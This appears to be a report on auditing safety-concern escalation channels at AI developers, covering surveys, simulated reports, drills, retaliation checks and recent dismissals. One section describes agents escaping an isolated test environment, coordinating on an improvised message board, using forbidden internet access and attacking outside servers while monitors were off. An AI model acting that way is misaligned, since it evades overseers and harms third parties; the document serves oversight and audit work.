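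Asking staff what they have done is usually better than asking what they would do. CCMI asks how often in the past month someone has "held back on giving a colleague honest and critical feedback". Serious safety concerns are rarer, so a year is a more useful period for questions about them.

| What to find out | Weak question | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the channel | Do you know how to report a concern? | Who would receive an anonymous report? (Check the answer against the policy) |
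| Comfort in the team | Is your team open? | When did you last disagree with your manager about a test, and what happened? |
| Belief that leaders act | Do leaders care about safety? | If you showed that a safeguard was weak, how likely is it that leaders would delay the release? |
| Past behaviour | Would you report a danger? | In the past year, did you see something that could cause serious harm? Whom did you tell? |

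An auditor can compare the last row with the company's records. Suppose 80 of the 600 people saw a serious danger, 50 of those told someone, and 12 used a formal channel, but the company logged only 5 reports that year. Several people may have reported the same concern, or some may have misremembered the date. If neither explains the gap, the channel is losing reports before anyone logs them. The survey would also show that 30 of the 80 who saw a danger told nobody, even though 90% of all respondents said they would report one.

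### Asking about silence

Some people won't admit to having hidden a safety concern, even anonymously. In a list experiment, a randomly chosen half of the staff see four harmless statements, such as "I worked from home last week". The other half see the same four plus "I kept quiet about a safety concern this year because I feared the consequences". Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true for them. If the first group averages 1.9 and the second 2.1, the difference implies that about 20% of staff kept quiet for that reason.

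This protects people unless all the statements, or none of them, are true, so the harmless ones should be a mix of common and rare experiences. The method also needs many respondents. With 300 people in each half and answers that typically vary by about one, the 95% margin of error is 16 points either way, so an estimate of 20% would have a range from 4% to 36%. For a safety team of 40, the margin would be about 62 points, too wide for the estimate to be useful.

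Randomised response is more precise. Each person privately rolls a die, answers "yes" on a one and "no" on a six, and otherwise tells the truth. If 30% say yes, the estimated share who kept quiet is (0.30 − 1/6) ÷ (4/6) = 20%. With 600 people, the margin of error is five to six percentage points. Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro (2016) tested both methods against the known result of a Mississippi referendum on abortion. Both were less biased than a direct question, and randomised response came closest to the actual vote. Randomised response works only if people follow the instructions, and some may refuse to say "yes" when it isn't true. Staff should roll a physical die, since a company could log a virtual one.

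### Stated willingness and real reporting

People overestimate how readily they would report wrongdoing. Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange (2012) had an experimenter ask 149 students to help recruit their friends for an apparently harmful study. The students could report him to an ethics committee, and 9% did. When the researchers described the same situation to a separate group of students, 65% predicted they would report him.

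The students had only a few minutes and no professional duty to object, so an AI developer's safety staff might well do better. But they would also have more to lose, including their jobs and equity. Attitudes weren't a reliable guide in Edmondson's hospitals either. The correlation between a unit's score for willingness to report and its detected errors was 0.55, which wasn't statistically significant with only eight units.

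If most staff say in a survey that they would report a safety concern, an auditor should give that result little weight. A survey in which few say so is more informative, because people who would report a concern have little reason to say they wouldn't.

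## Running simulated concerns and escalation drills

An auditor can test an escalation path by submitting a made-up report or by having the company's leaders rehearse a decision. A survey can show how many people say they would report a danger, but not what would happen to their report. Waiting for real reports is slow, because a safety group of 200 may submit only a few a year, and those may all be minor.

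### Hotline checks, simulated concerns and drills

In a hotline check, someone sends a message marked as a test and confirms that it arrives and gets a reply. With a simulated concern, handlers receive a made-up report that they believe is real. In an announced drill, leaders know the danger is invented but must decide how to respond before a deadline.

| Test | Who knows it's a test | What it can show | What it misses |
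|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline check | Everyone involved | The link works and messages travel both ways | Whether a handler would recognise a serious warning |
| Simulated concern | A few directors and helpers | How handlers sort, pass on and answer a report | Whether leaders would act on it |
| Announced drill | Everyone involved | Whether the right people can reach a decision in time | Everyday habits, and behaviour when money is at stake |

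None of these tests shows whether employees would speak up, because each starts after someone has decided to report a concern.

Hotline checks take little effort and are worth doing. For *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School contacted the hotlines of nearly 250 companies with made-up enquiries about misconduct. About a fifth of the companies had an obstacle that made reporting harder.

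### What covert tests have found

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has tested a complaints system more thoroughly. Undercover GAO staff filed ten made-up complaints with the Labor Department division that enforces the minimum wage (Kutz and Meyer, 2009, *Wage and Hour Division's Complaint Intake and Investigative Processes*). Other GAO staff posed as the employers, using scripts based on real cases, so that someone would answer when an investigator called.

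The division handled one of the ten complaints successfully. It never entered five in its database, and it recorded two as paid even though the callers had reported that they hadn't received the money. One caller left seven messages and got no reply. The division said child labour complaints were its top priority, but four months after an anonymous caller reported children operating heavy machinery, it had done nothing. One investigator claimed to have checked an employer's revenue in a tax database that the division couldn't access.

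Much of this would not have appeared in the division's own records. GAO also took a random sample of cases that the division had tried to settle by phone, but later learned that the list it sampled from was substantially incomplete. Many offices had a policy of not recording failed attempts. Once a complaint was in the database and had an investigator, the division often handled it adequately. An auditor who samples only from an AI developer's intake log could likewise miss unrecorded concerns and wrongly conclude that the channel works.

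The Labor Department decided to hire 250 inspectors after these findings, according to ISHN's *Critical GAO findings spur Labor Department to hire 250*.

Covert tests can also find serious failures even when staff know testers may come. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover Homeland Security teams got mock explosives or banned weapons past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The testers knew the system's weaknesses, so an ordinary smuggler would probably have failed more often. For the same reason, most simulated concerns should resemble what staff really write, rather than puzzles few handlers could solve.

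### Designing a simulated concern

The independent directors should authorise the test in writing, because the chief executive may be one of the people it tests. Handlers, their managers and the executives who would receive the report shouldn't know about the test. The auditor needs a few helpers inside the company, including someone in security who can stop a search for the author and someone close to the decision-maker who can intercept the report. Many developers may have no internal audit team to run the test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave seven of the twelve developers a score of zero for involving internal audit.

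The auditor then writes several reports of different kinds, ideally with help from a former safety researcher. For example:

| Kind | Report | What a good handler does |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | "I'm not comfortable with how certain the release summary is about the biology results. Other people have doubts too." | Asks the author a question within a day |
| Technical | "Last week's hacking test ran with the model's code tool switched off. With it on, the model solves 9 of 20 tasks. The summary says 2." | Gets the original text to an expert who didn't run the test |
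| About an executive | "[Name] told the release meeting that the outside testers had finished. They haven't sent their report." | Sends it to an independent director and tells nobody who works for the executive |

A competent handler will check the facts, and the technical report would not be believable if the logs didn't show the test it described. GAO solved this problem by inventing employers who answered the phone. An AI developer could reuse a real flaw that it fixed in an earlier model, or have an engineer who knows about the drill prepare matching files.

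The report must not cast suspicion on a real employee, so the auditor should choose facts that many people could know.

Any executive accused in a made-up report should agree beforehand to being accused, without knowing when the report will arrive or what it will say. The directors should keep a dated letter stating that the allegation is false. An executive who has agreed can tell the auditor whether anyone warned them about the report, which is one of the main things to find out.

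The auditor should test every entry point that staff might use. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three: an emergency alerting system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Posting a technical warning in the forum would test whether anyone moves it to a more urgent channel. Managers are another entry point, and testing them may reveal the most because they often write nothing down. But a volunteer raising a simulated concern would have to mislead their own manager, so the directors should promise the volunteer protection in writing and reveal the test within days.

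At each handover, the auditor records when one person passed the report on and when the next person opened it. The hotline provider's records, the case log and message histories should supply these times. An automatic acknowledgement doesn't count as someone opening the report.

The directors should approve the pass criteria before the auditor submits anything. Otherwise it's easy to decide afterwards that nine days was reasonable. For the technical report above, they might require a person to reply within one working day, an expert to read the original within two, and the report to reach the decision-maker, with its figures intact, within three.

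The auditor must stop the test at once if:

- someone is about to delay a real release or notify a public authority;
- someone starts questioning a real employee or trying to identify the author;
- a real emergency needs the same handlers.

Anyone about to take one of these steps needs a quick way to find out that the report is simulated, such as a phone number for the directors' lawyer. Under these rules, a simulated concern should normally end when it reaches the decision-maker, so testing the decision itself requires a drill.

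Afterwards, the auditor should tell the handlers what happened, ask for their explanation, and remove the made-up cases from the company's statistics and from the reports it shares with directors under SB 53. The results should describe the channel rather than rank individuals. Dishonesty is an exception, and GAO gave the Labor Department's inspector general information about the investigator who had lied.

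### How many simulated concerns to submit

If a channel loses a share *p* of concerns, the chance that 20 simulated concerns all get through is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 14%. So if all 20 get through, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the channel loses no more than about 14% of concerns. If one of the 20 fails, that limit rises to about 22%.

A clean result is much better at ruling out a very bad channel than at confirming a good one. The path in the earlier example, with six handovers that each succeed 95% of the time, loses about 26% of concerns:

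| Concerns submitted, none lost | Highest loss rate not ruled out | Chance of this result if the path loses 26% | Chance if it loses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 16% | 74% |
| 20 | 14% | 0.2% | 36% |
| 59 | 5% | Almost zero | 5% |

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the auditor would need to run 299 simulated concerns without a failure. No AI developer's handlers could plausibly mistake that many for real concerns.

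These calculations assume that the concerns are independent and typical of what staff report. Twenty reports sent to the same handler in one week mostly measure how that handler performed that week. Estimates for smaller groups of reports are also very imprecise. If five of the 20 reports are about executives and all five get through, the channel could still lose up to 45% of reports about executives.

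Six simulated concerns a year is probably a sensible number for most developers. A path that loses 26% of concerns would have an 84% chance of losing at least one of the six, and the auditor can then investigate where it went. The auditor shouldn't conclude from six successes that the path is reliable. Combining results over several years would help only if the company kept the same procedure and mostly the same staff.

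### Drills with a deadline

Nuclear plants and airports have long run announced drills. US nuclear plants must declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the readings that call for one, and notify state and local authorities within another 15. They hold a major exercise every two years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tracks how often staff classify emergencies and notify authorities correctly and on time, in drills and real events combined. A plant that falls below 90% over two years gets extra scrutiny.

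In 2011 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its rules to require nuclear plants to vary their exercises more, including some with little or no release of radiation, because staff had learned to expect a release. An AI developer should likewise include some warnings in its drills that turn out to be mistaken. Otherwise leaders will learn that the right answer in a drill is always to delay.

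Large US airports must hold a full-scale emergency exercise at least every three years. In 1987 emergency services around Sioux City, Iowa, rehearsed the crash of a large airliner. Two years later, United Airlines Flight 232 crashed there, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived. The rehearsal probably helped, but the crash also happened during a shift change at the local hospitals, so twice the usual staff were available.

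A drill at an AI developer might involve an imaginary release at 5 pm. If engineers need an hour to stop a release, leaders must decide by 4 pm whether to stop it.

| Time | What happens | Since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 am | A tester reports that a biology test ran with the model's search tool switched off | – |
| 9:20 am | Compliance opens the report | 20 min |
| 10:30 am | An expert confirms that the mistake could have hidden a dangerous ability | 1 h 10 min |
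| 10:50 am | Compliance sends the report to the chair of the safety advisory group | 20 min |
| 2:10 pm | The chair gets off a flight and reads it | 3 h 20 min |
| 3:00 pm | The group recommends a delay | 50 min |
| 4:20 pm | The chief executive's delegate orders the delay | 1 h 20 min |
| 4:35 pm | Compliance tells the tester | 15 min |

The company made the safer choice 40 minutes before the release but still failed, because the order came 20 minutes too late to stop it. The company spent nearly half of the 7 hours and 20 minutes between the report and the decision waiting for the chair. If a deputy had opened the report within 20 minutes, the company could have decided at about 1:20 pm.

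OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would allow a quicker route in urgent cases. Staff can request a "fast track" from the Safety Advisory Group, whose chair should coordinate an immediate response with the company's leaders. Leaders can also decide without the group. But the framework sets no time limit for the fast track and doesn't name a deputy for the chair, so a drill should test whether Compliance knows it can go straight to the leaders.

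Another solution is to hold the release until someone decides. OpenAI does something similar with its automated monitoring. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, the company halts the process that triggered it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* proposes giving each group involved in the company's safety decisions a "big red button" to stop things in an emergency until leaders have properly considered the matter. To keep baseless reports from blocking releases, a developer could require an expert to confirm the concern before the hold begins. Under that rule, the release in the drill above would have been put on hold at 10:30 am.

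### What AI developers say about drills

In the first version of its framework, from December 2023, OpenAI put its Preparedness team in charge of safety drills. The company had promised "regular safety drills to stress-test against the pressures of our business". In the April 2025 version, OpenAI said it would "deprioritize safety drills" and was moving to "a more durable approach of continuously red-teaming and assessing the effectiveness" of its safeguards.

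Red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses, is a good way to test a filter or a monitor, and OpenAI can do it far more often than it can assemble its executives for a drill. But it doesn't test whether people pass on a warning or act on it under business pressure, which was the stated purpose of the drills.

OpenAI's Hugging Face incident illustrates the difference. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports, from the chief scientist's account, that the model that broke into Hugging Face's systems wasn't monitored because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. Red-teaming the monitor would not have revealed that it was switched off for this model. A drill could have tested what would happen if an engineer objected to running the model without it, though there's no public evidence that anyone did object.

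Constantin also reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 update. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, gave early guidelines for documenting safety during training and said the company was working on a framework to codify them. An auditor should check whether the newest text restores drills, and who would run them now that the Preparedness team no longer exists.

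OpenAI still holds some exercises. A spokesperson told Curi (2026), for *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, that it "conducts preparedness exercises" in which teams work through possible scenarios. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi found that the AI companies' planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe focused mainly on educating members of Congress. Such an exercise could start after the harm and never involve a warning from staff. The auditor should ask for the scripts and check whether any begins with an employee's report.

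Anthropic's promise to test its hotline periodically applies more directly to reporting channels, but the company could keep it by testing the hotline alone. In version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, Anthropic also promised exercises to prepare for incidents such as stolen model weights or a pause in training. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so an auditor should ask whether that commitment still stands and request the results of any exercises.

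A new procedure is a good reason to hold a drill early. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. A drill in the first few months would catch mistakes, such as an old address or an untrained handler, before someone uses the process to make a serious report.

### Objections to testing this way

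Deceiving staff can damage their trust. In December 2020 the web company GoDaddy sent employees an email promising a holiday bonus that was actually a phishing test. It apologised after a public outcry. A simulated concern deceives far fewer people, and an AI developer can tell all staff at the start of the year that it will test its channels without saying when. It should never use fake reports to find out which employees are willing to complain. Even with these precautions, someone who gets a slow answer to a real concern may wonder whether the handler took it for a test. Handlers therefore need a firm rule to treat every report as real.

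Handlers may also spot the tests, or hear about them in advance. In 2003, guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee did unusually well against four mock attacks. The Energy Department's inspector general found that two of the guards had seen computer simulations of the attacks beforehand, and called the results tainted. After a series of simulated concerns, the auditor can ask handlers to pick out the fakes from a list of all the reports they received. If they correctly identify 10 of 20, only the other 10 are good evidence, and even if none of those failed, the channel could still lose up to 26% of reports. Some handlers will deny having noticed. If handlers treat every report carefully because any of them might be a test, staff benefit, but the results will overstate how well the channel would work without testing.

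Simulated concerns also take time away from real ones. If a developer receives 12 safety concerns a year, 20 simulated ones would make up 63% of the caseload, while six would make up a third. The auditor can save the experts' time by ending most tests once an expert has read the report and asked a sensible question. This leaves less evidence about the later handovers, but the drill can partly replace it. Nobody should submit a simulated concern in the days before a major release, even though that's when the channel matters most.

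The hardest objection to answer is that a drill can't reproduce commercial pressure. The company can make the scenario more realistic by using its real revenue forecasts, having a sales executive argue for going ahead, and making the decision-maker write to a customer who is waiting for the model. But everyone knows that delaying an imaginary release costs nothing. An auditor should therefore give a failed drill more weight than a successful one, because leaders who can't decide in time during a drill are unlikely to do better when a delay would cost millions.

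## Tracing real concerns and what happened to the people who raised them

Tracing means following a real concern through the company's records, which often still include messages from the staff who raised it. Those staff were under the pressure of a real launch, which drills can't reproduce. An auditor can work forwards from the first mention of a concern to the final decision, or backwards from an incident to its earliest warning.

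### Finding concerns that nobody logged

Because the hotline's log is incomplete, most of the sample should come from elsewhere:

- **Launch reviews:** comments that someone closed without answering, and warnings that appear in early drafts of a risk summary but not in the final one.
- **Messages:** phrases such as "not comfortable", "did anyone check" or "should we delay" in the channels where teams discuss tests.
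- **Bug trackers:** problems that someone marked "won't fix" shortly before a release.
- **Exit interviews:** the company's notes, plus new interviews with people who left in the past two years, once the company has released them from any confidentiality clause that would stop them talking.

It helps to choose the releases before searching, for example three that staff argued about and three that seemed uneventful. The auditor then looks for concerns raised in the six weeks before each release. For each concern, the auditor notes its original wording, when each person received it, what they passed on, who decided, and when the person who raised it heard back. If the trail ends in a meeting without minutes, the auditor can interview the attendees separately.

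Two separate searches also give a rough idea of how many concerns both missed. Suppose a search of messages finds 30 concerns and interviews find 20, with 12 appearing in both. The interviews caught 12 of the 30 concerns in the messages, or 40%. If they caught 40% of all concerns, there were about 50 (20 ÷ 0.4), and the auditor has found 38. If the company's log holds only 15, it is missing about 70% of the estimated 50. The true total is probably higher, because a concern that caused a big argument is likely to turn up in both searches.

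Searching messages could also make staff more guarded. The company should tell them about the search beforehand and limit it to work channels. An outside firm should run the search and keep the senders' names from managers.

### Working backwards from the Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI models broke into servers at Hugging Face, a host for AI models and datasets. They had escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. People at OpenAI had known about parts of the problem on at least four earlier occasions.

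The earliest warning came from two employees who emailed top executives months before the breach, according to a New York Times report carried in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). They were worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The Times saw the messages, but the claim that OpenAI then added no security measures comes from the employees, who weren't authorised to speak publicly.

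OpenAI described the other three occasions in a technical report on 26 August.

| When | What someone at OpenAI knew | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Months before July | Two employees thought the company was monitoring its newest models poorly | Executives said the tests had to move fast |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent (a model working on a task by itself) using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI's account doesn't name anyone the team told |
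| 27 June | On-call staff traced an alert to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board | They advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of an internal server | They repaired it, and the tests resumed on 7 July |

On-call staff knew about the message board on 27 June, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response were still not aware of it eight days later. The repair wiped the board, and agents built a new one the day after the tests resumed. An auditor would ask for the on-call team's notes from 27 June and check who could read them on 5 July.

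OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs contributed to the incident. It writes that some signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but its technical report published the same day uses "could have". An auditor should ask OpenAI which it means, because "should" implies that someone broke a procedure or that OpenAI lacked one it needed.

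### When the warning has already reached the top

The two employees' emails reached people with authority, so a faster channel wouldn't have helped. The auditor has to look at what the executives did with the emails.

The auditor would first check whether either email appears in the log of OpenAI's Compliance team or in the papers of the Safety Advisory Group, because Compliance can't review an email that nobody forwards.

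A release date explains why the executives wanted to go ahead, but not whether the monitoring was good enough. They may have had a better reason, such as trusting the isolated environment to contain the models. If so, someone should have written it down before the tests continued. The auditor would also ask whether anyone told the two employees they could take the matter further, and whether the board's Safety and Security Committee knew that some tests ran without monitors.

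OpenAI responded that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to another newspaper's summary of The New York Times report and the company's response. This assurance is too general to settle any of these questions.

The warning now looks prescient. OpenAI found that its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, weren't running on these tests. It also found that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. But the company used hindsight to improve its monitoring for the investigation, so the monitors it had in the spring might have caught less. It isn't public whether the emails mentioned these particular tests. To judge the executives fairly, an auditor should count the similar warnings they received about tests that went well. If there were dozens, it is easier to see why these two didn't stand out, though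 each still needed an answer.

Outside investigators haven't filled this gap. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the models did, and reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were out of scope. METR therefore couldn't have traced a warning from the spring. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough investigation requires being able to interview staff.

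Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained to OpenAI in September about the limits on METR's inquiry. He also asked about reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests, and wrote that no OpenAI document had confirmed or denied them. An auditor could check the system logs for disconnections and then ask whether any engineer had objected.

OpenAI is adding rules on which model behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can pause a test or approve restarting it. These rules would address the failures between May and July. They might not have helped the two employees, who were reporting missing monitoring rather than a model that had misbehaved.

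### Testing for retaliation

The auditor also has to trace what happened to the people who raised concerns. The number of retaliation claims is a poor measure of this, so for each penalty against them, the auditor has to check whether the company's stated reason fits the evidence better than retaliation does.

The timing of a dismissal is easy to misread, because someone who raises a concern every month will always have raised one in the month before it. Knowing when the company first considered acting against them is more useful. If an investigation began before the person raised the concern, the concern didn't cause it, although it may still have made the penalty harsher.

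**Comparison** means checking what happened to people who did the same thing but hadn't raised a concern. The comparison is fair only if the company looked equally hard at both groups, because investigators who search only outspoken employees' phones will find rule-breaking only among those employees.

The auditor identifies everyone who proposed, investigated or approved the penalty, and checks whether they knew about the concern and whether it criticised their work. Even if the approver knew nothing about the concern, the penalty may still have been unfair, because a manager who did know may have chosen the evidence the approver saw.

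The auditor tracks each person's pay, promotions, projects and any departure for at least a year after they raise a concern, to look for quieter forms of retaliation.

Suppose 40 people raised concerns and 8 of them left within a year, at a company where 12% of staff usually leave. About five departures would be normal. The chance of eight or more is

1 − Σ C(40, *k*) × 0.12ᵏ × 0.88⁴⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.10, adding up *k* from 0 to 7.

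Chance alone would produce a result like this about 10% of the time, so the result justifies interviewing the eight but doesn't show retaliation. A normal result would also be only weak evidence against retaliation. The probability falls below 5% only at nine departures, and even if raising a concern doubled the risk of leaving, to 24%, a group of 40 would have fewer than nine departures about 35% of the time.

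The auditor should compare departures among people who raised concerns with the usual departure rate for similar jobs. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several departures from OpenAI's safety and alignment teams, including its head of safety systems. If 20% of comparable staff leave each year, the auditor should expect eight departures a year among 40 people who raised concerns. But if safety staff are leaving because the company punishes or ignores them, comparing them only with other safety staff hides the problem. The auditor should therefore make the comparison twice, using the rate for safety staff and the rate for other staff, and ask people why they left.

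### The dismissals of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said in a statement on 9 October that an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

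Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), a summary of reports by TechCrunch and CNBC, adds that a spokesperson alleged a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. OpenAI didn't directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken. In an internal memo, a research leader praised their work and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

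The researchers dispute OpenAI's account. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking to the press and say they don't believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Their situations differ:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation as it went along.
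- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He says board members and executives knew about this, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. In Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by whistleblower advocates, he is quoted as saying OpenAI told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".
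- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do, and that she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive email by accident.

An auditor should test each dismissal separately, because one could be justified and another not.

Twenty House Democrats, led by Casar, wrote to Altman on 29 October. According to Constantin's description of the letter in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026), OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Greenblatt was one of the three outsiders who had investigated the breach at OpenAI's offices. People use disappearing messages to hide leaks, but also out of ordinary caution, and a sender who leaked nothing can't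 use the deleted messages to prove it. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and noted that its August reply to Casar hadn't mentioned the two employees' warnings. They wanted answers by 13 November. An auditor should request OpenAI's reply to these questions early and check it against the personnel files.

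The public evidence on timing is mixed. Bot Mutiny reports that all three had posted on X in September about safety or slowing AI development. But Korbak and colleagues mention in their letter that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on slowing down, so that view alone doesn't explain why OpenAI picked out these three. There may also have been a wider security crackdown. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. If the arrest led the company to investigate staff in every department, the records should show it.

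There is little to compare the dismissals with. Woo and Palazzolo report in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that in 2024 OpenAI also dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking. Both had worked on safety, so their cases don't show how the company treats alleged leakers in other teams.

OpenAI's internal records could resolve much of the dispute:

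| What to find out | Would support OpenAI | Would support the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| What started the investigation | A suspected leak or security alert | A complaint about their views or their contact with outsiders |
| The rule in force at the time | Written down, with evidence that they knew it | Unclear, or written afterwards |
| How others who dealt with METR behaved | They followed the rule, or lost their jobs for breaking it | They did the same and kept their jobs |
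| What managers had approved | Less than the researchers shared | Everything they shared |
| Who approved the dismissals | Someone with no stake in their warnings | Someone they had criticised |

Some of these files will contain model designs that OpenAI can reasonably keep secret, but it can show them to an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement. The researchers addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, among others, so the auditor can trace it forwards like any other concern, checking whether the committee discussed it, saw the evidence behind the dismissals and replied.

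### The executive dismissed in January

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior executive who worked on safety policy. She had warned that a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT would harm users and that the company's safeguards against child exploitation weren't effective enough, according to *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a statement by the campaign group Demand Progress that cites The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called this "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

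Sayidali and colleagues point out that the dismissal came within weeks of her objections, and that almost nobody can prove it was retaliation. OpenAI would also find it hard to prove its case in public, because it may owe confidentiality to the colleague who complained. That colleague may have acted in good faith and could face retaliation too.

An auditor could find out when the colleague first complained, whether the investigator reported to anyone who wanted adult mode released, and what penalties OpenAI had imposed for similar findings. If OpenAI usually gave a warning for comparable conduct, it would have to explain why it dismissed her.

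Even if the discrimination finding was sound, someone still had to consider her warnings about adult mode and child safety. The auditor should check who took them over when she left, and whether that person had the authority to delay the release.

### The effect on colleagues

Developers have to be able to dismiss safety staff who mishandle secrets. If raising a concern made someone impossible to dismiss, people could raise concerns just to protect their jobs. But colleagues see only that OpenAI dismissed outspoken people, and they may become more cautious about speaking up even if every dismissal was justified.

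Korbak and colleagues write that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Even if OpenAI is right about the three researchers, staff need to know which rule the researchers broke, or they may stop talking to outside evaluators. Staff have even more reason to stay quiet if the researchers are right. The two employees who emailed executives about monitoring didn't lose their jobs, but the answer they got could also discourage the next person from raising a concern.

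OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty without discussing anyone's case. It could give staff examples of what they may share with evaluators such as METR, name someone who can approve other disclosures in writing, and promise not to punish anyone who follows that approval. The researchers asked the company to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. According to Bot Mutiny, the internal memo expressed agreement with their recommendations, so an auditor can check whether OpenAI has written such rules and whether staff know about them.

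The auditor can also check whether staff report fewer concerns after a dismissal. If a company normally logs 12 safety concerns a quarter and gets 5 in the quarter after a dismissal, chance alone would produce a fall that large only about 2% of the time. At OpenAI, the Hugging Face breach may have raised the number of reports just before the October dismissals, so a return to normal could be mistaken for fear of reporting. The auditor should therefore ask staff whether they have held back a concern since October, and count how often they still contact outside evaluators.

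## Telling a working channel from one that exists on paper

After the surveys, drills and traces, an auditor has to decide whether an escalation path works or exists mainly on paper. This is hard because both kinds of path can have the same policy, the same hotline and a log full of closed cases.

### Why companies keep procedures they don't use

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that many organisations adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them. These structures bring legitimacy and resources, but following them closely can get in the way of the work. Organisations therefore often keep the formal structure separate from the work, which sociologists call decoupling, and this can happen without anyone intending to deceive. An AI developer might set up a hotline to satisfy SB 53 and investors, while its engineers go on settling arguments about releases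 as they always have.

Later researchers applied this idea to compliance programmes. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec argued in 2003 that US law rewards companies for having these programmes even though courts struggle to tell real ones from cosmetic ones. Lauren Edelman and colleagues found in 2011 that federal judges in discrimination cases increasingly treated an employer's grievance procedure as evidence of fairness without checking whether it worked. In a 2010 case study of a financial company, Tammy MacLean and Michael Behnam described staff who saw that compliance had little to do with sales and stopped taking it seriously. The study covered only one company, which had a known scandal, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

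A procedure adopted for show can also come into real use. In 2010, András Tilcsik described a government agency where the people hired to run a ceremonial budgeting system believed in it and eventually got it used. An auditor who finds a neglected channel should look for staff who believe in it before recommending a new channel.

### Wells Fargo's ethics line

The US bank Wells Fargo set its branch staff sales goals that many couldn't meet honestly. The bank acknowledged that staff had created as many as 2.1 million accounts without authorisation from 2011 to 2015 (Los Angeles Times, 2017). During those years the bank had a hotline, the EthicsLine, and a policy against retaliation.

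Staff used the hotline heavily. In its January 2020 *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition*, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, alleged that complaints to the hotline rose every year from 2006 to 2014. Nearly half of the cases the bank investigated were about sales abuses. John Stumpf, the chief executive until October 2016, agreed under oath that employees had done all they could to complain about the sales goals. The bank did not drop the goals until the month he left.

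Wells Fargo's EthicsLine partly worked. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the independent directors of the bank's board, found that the bank's investigators worked independently of the branches, and the bank dismissed thousands of people for sales abuses. The EthicsLine was much worse at handling complaints about the sales goals themselves. One employee told executives in 2012 that they did not want their own branch investigated, because the problem was upper management raising goals to the "must cheat to achieve" level.

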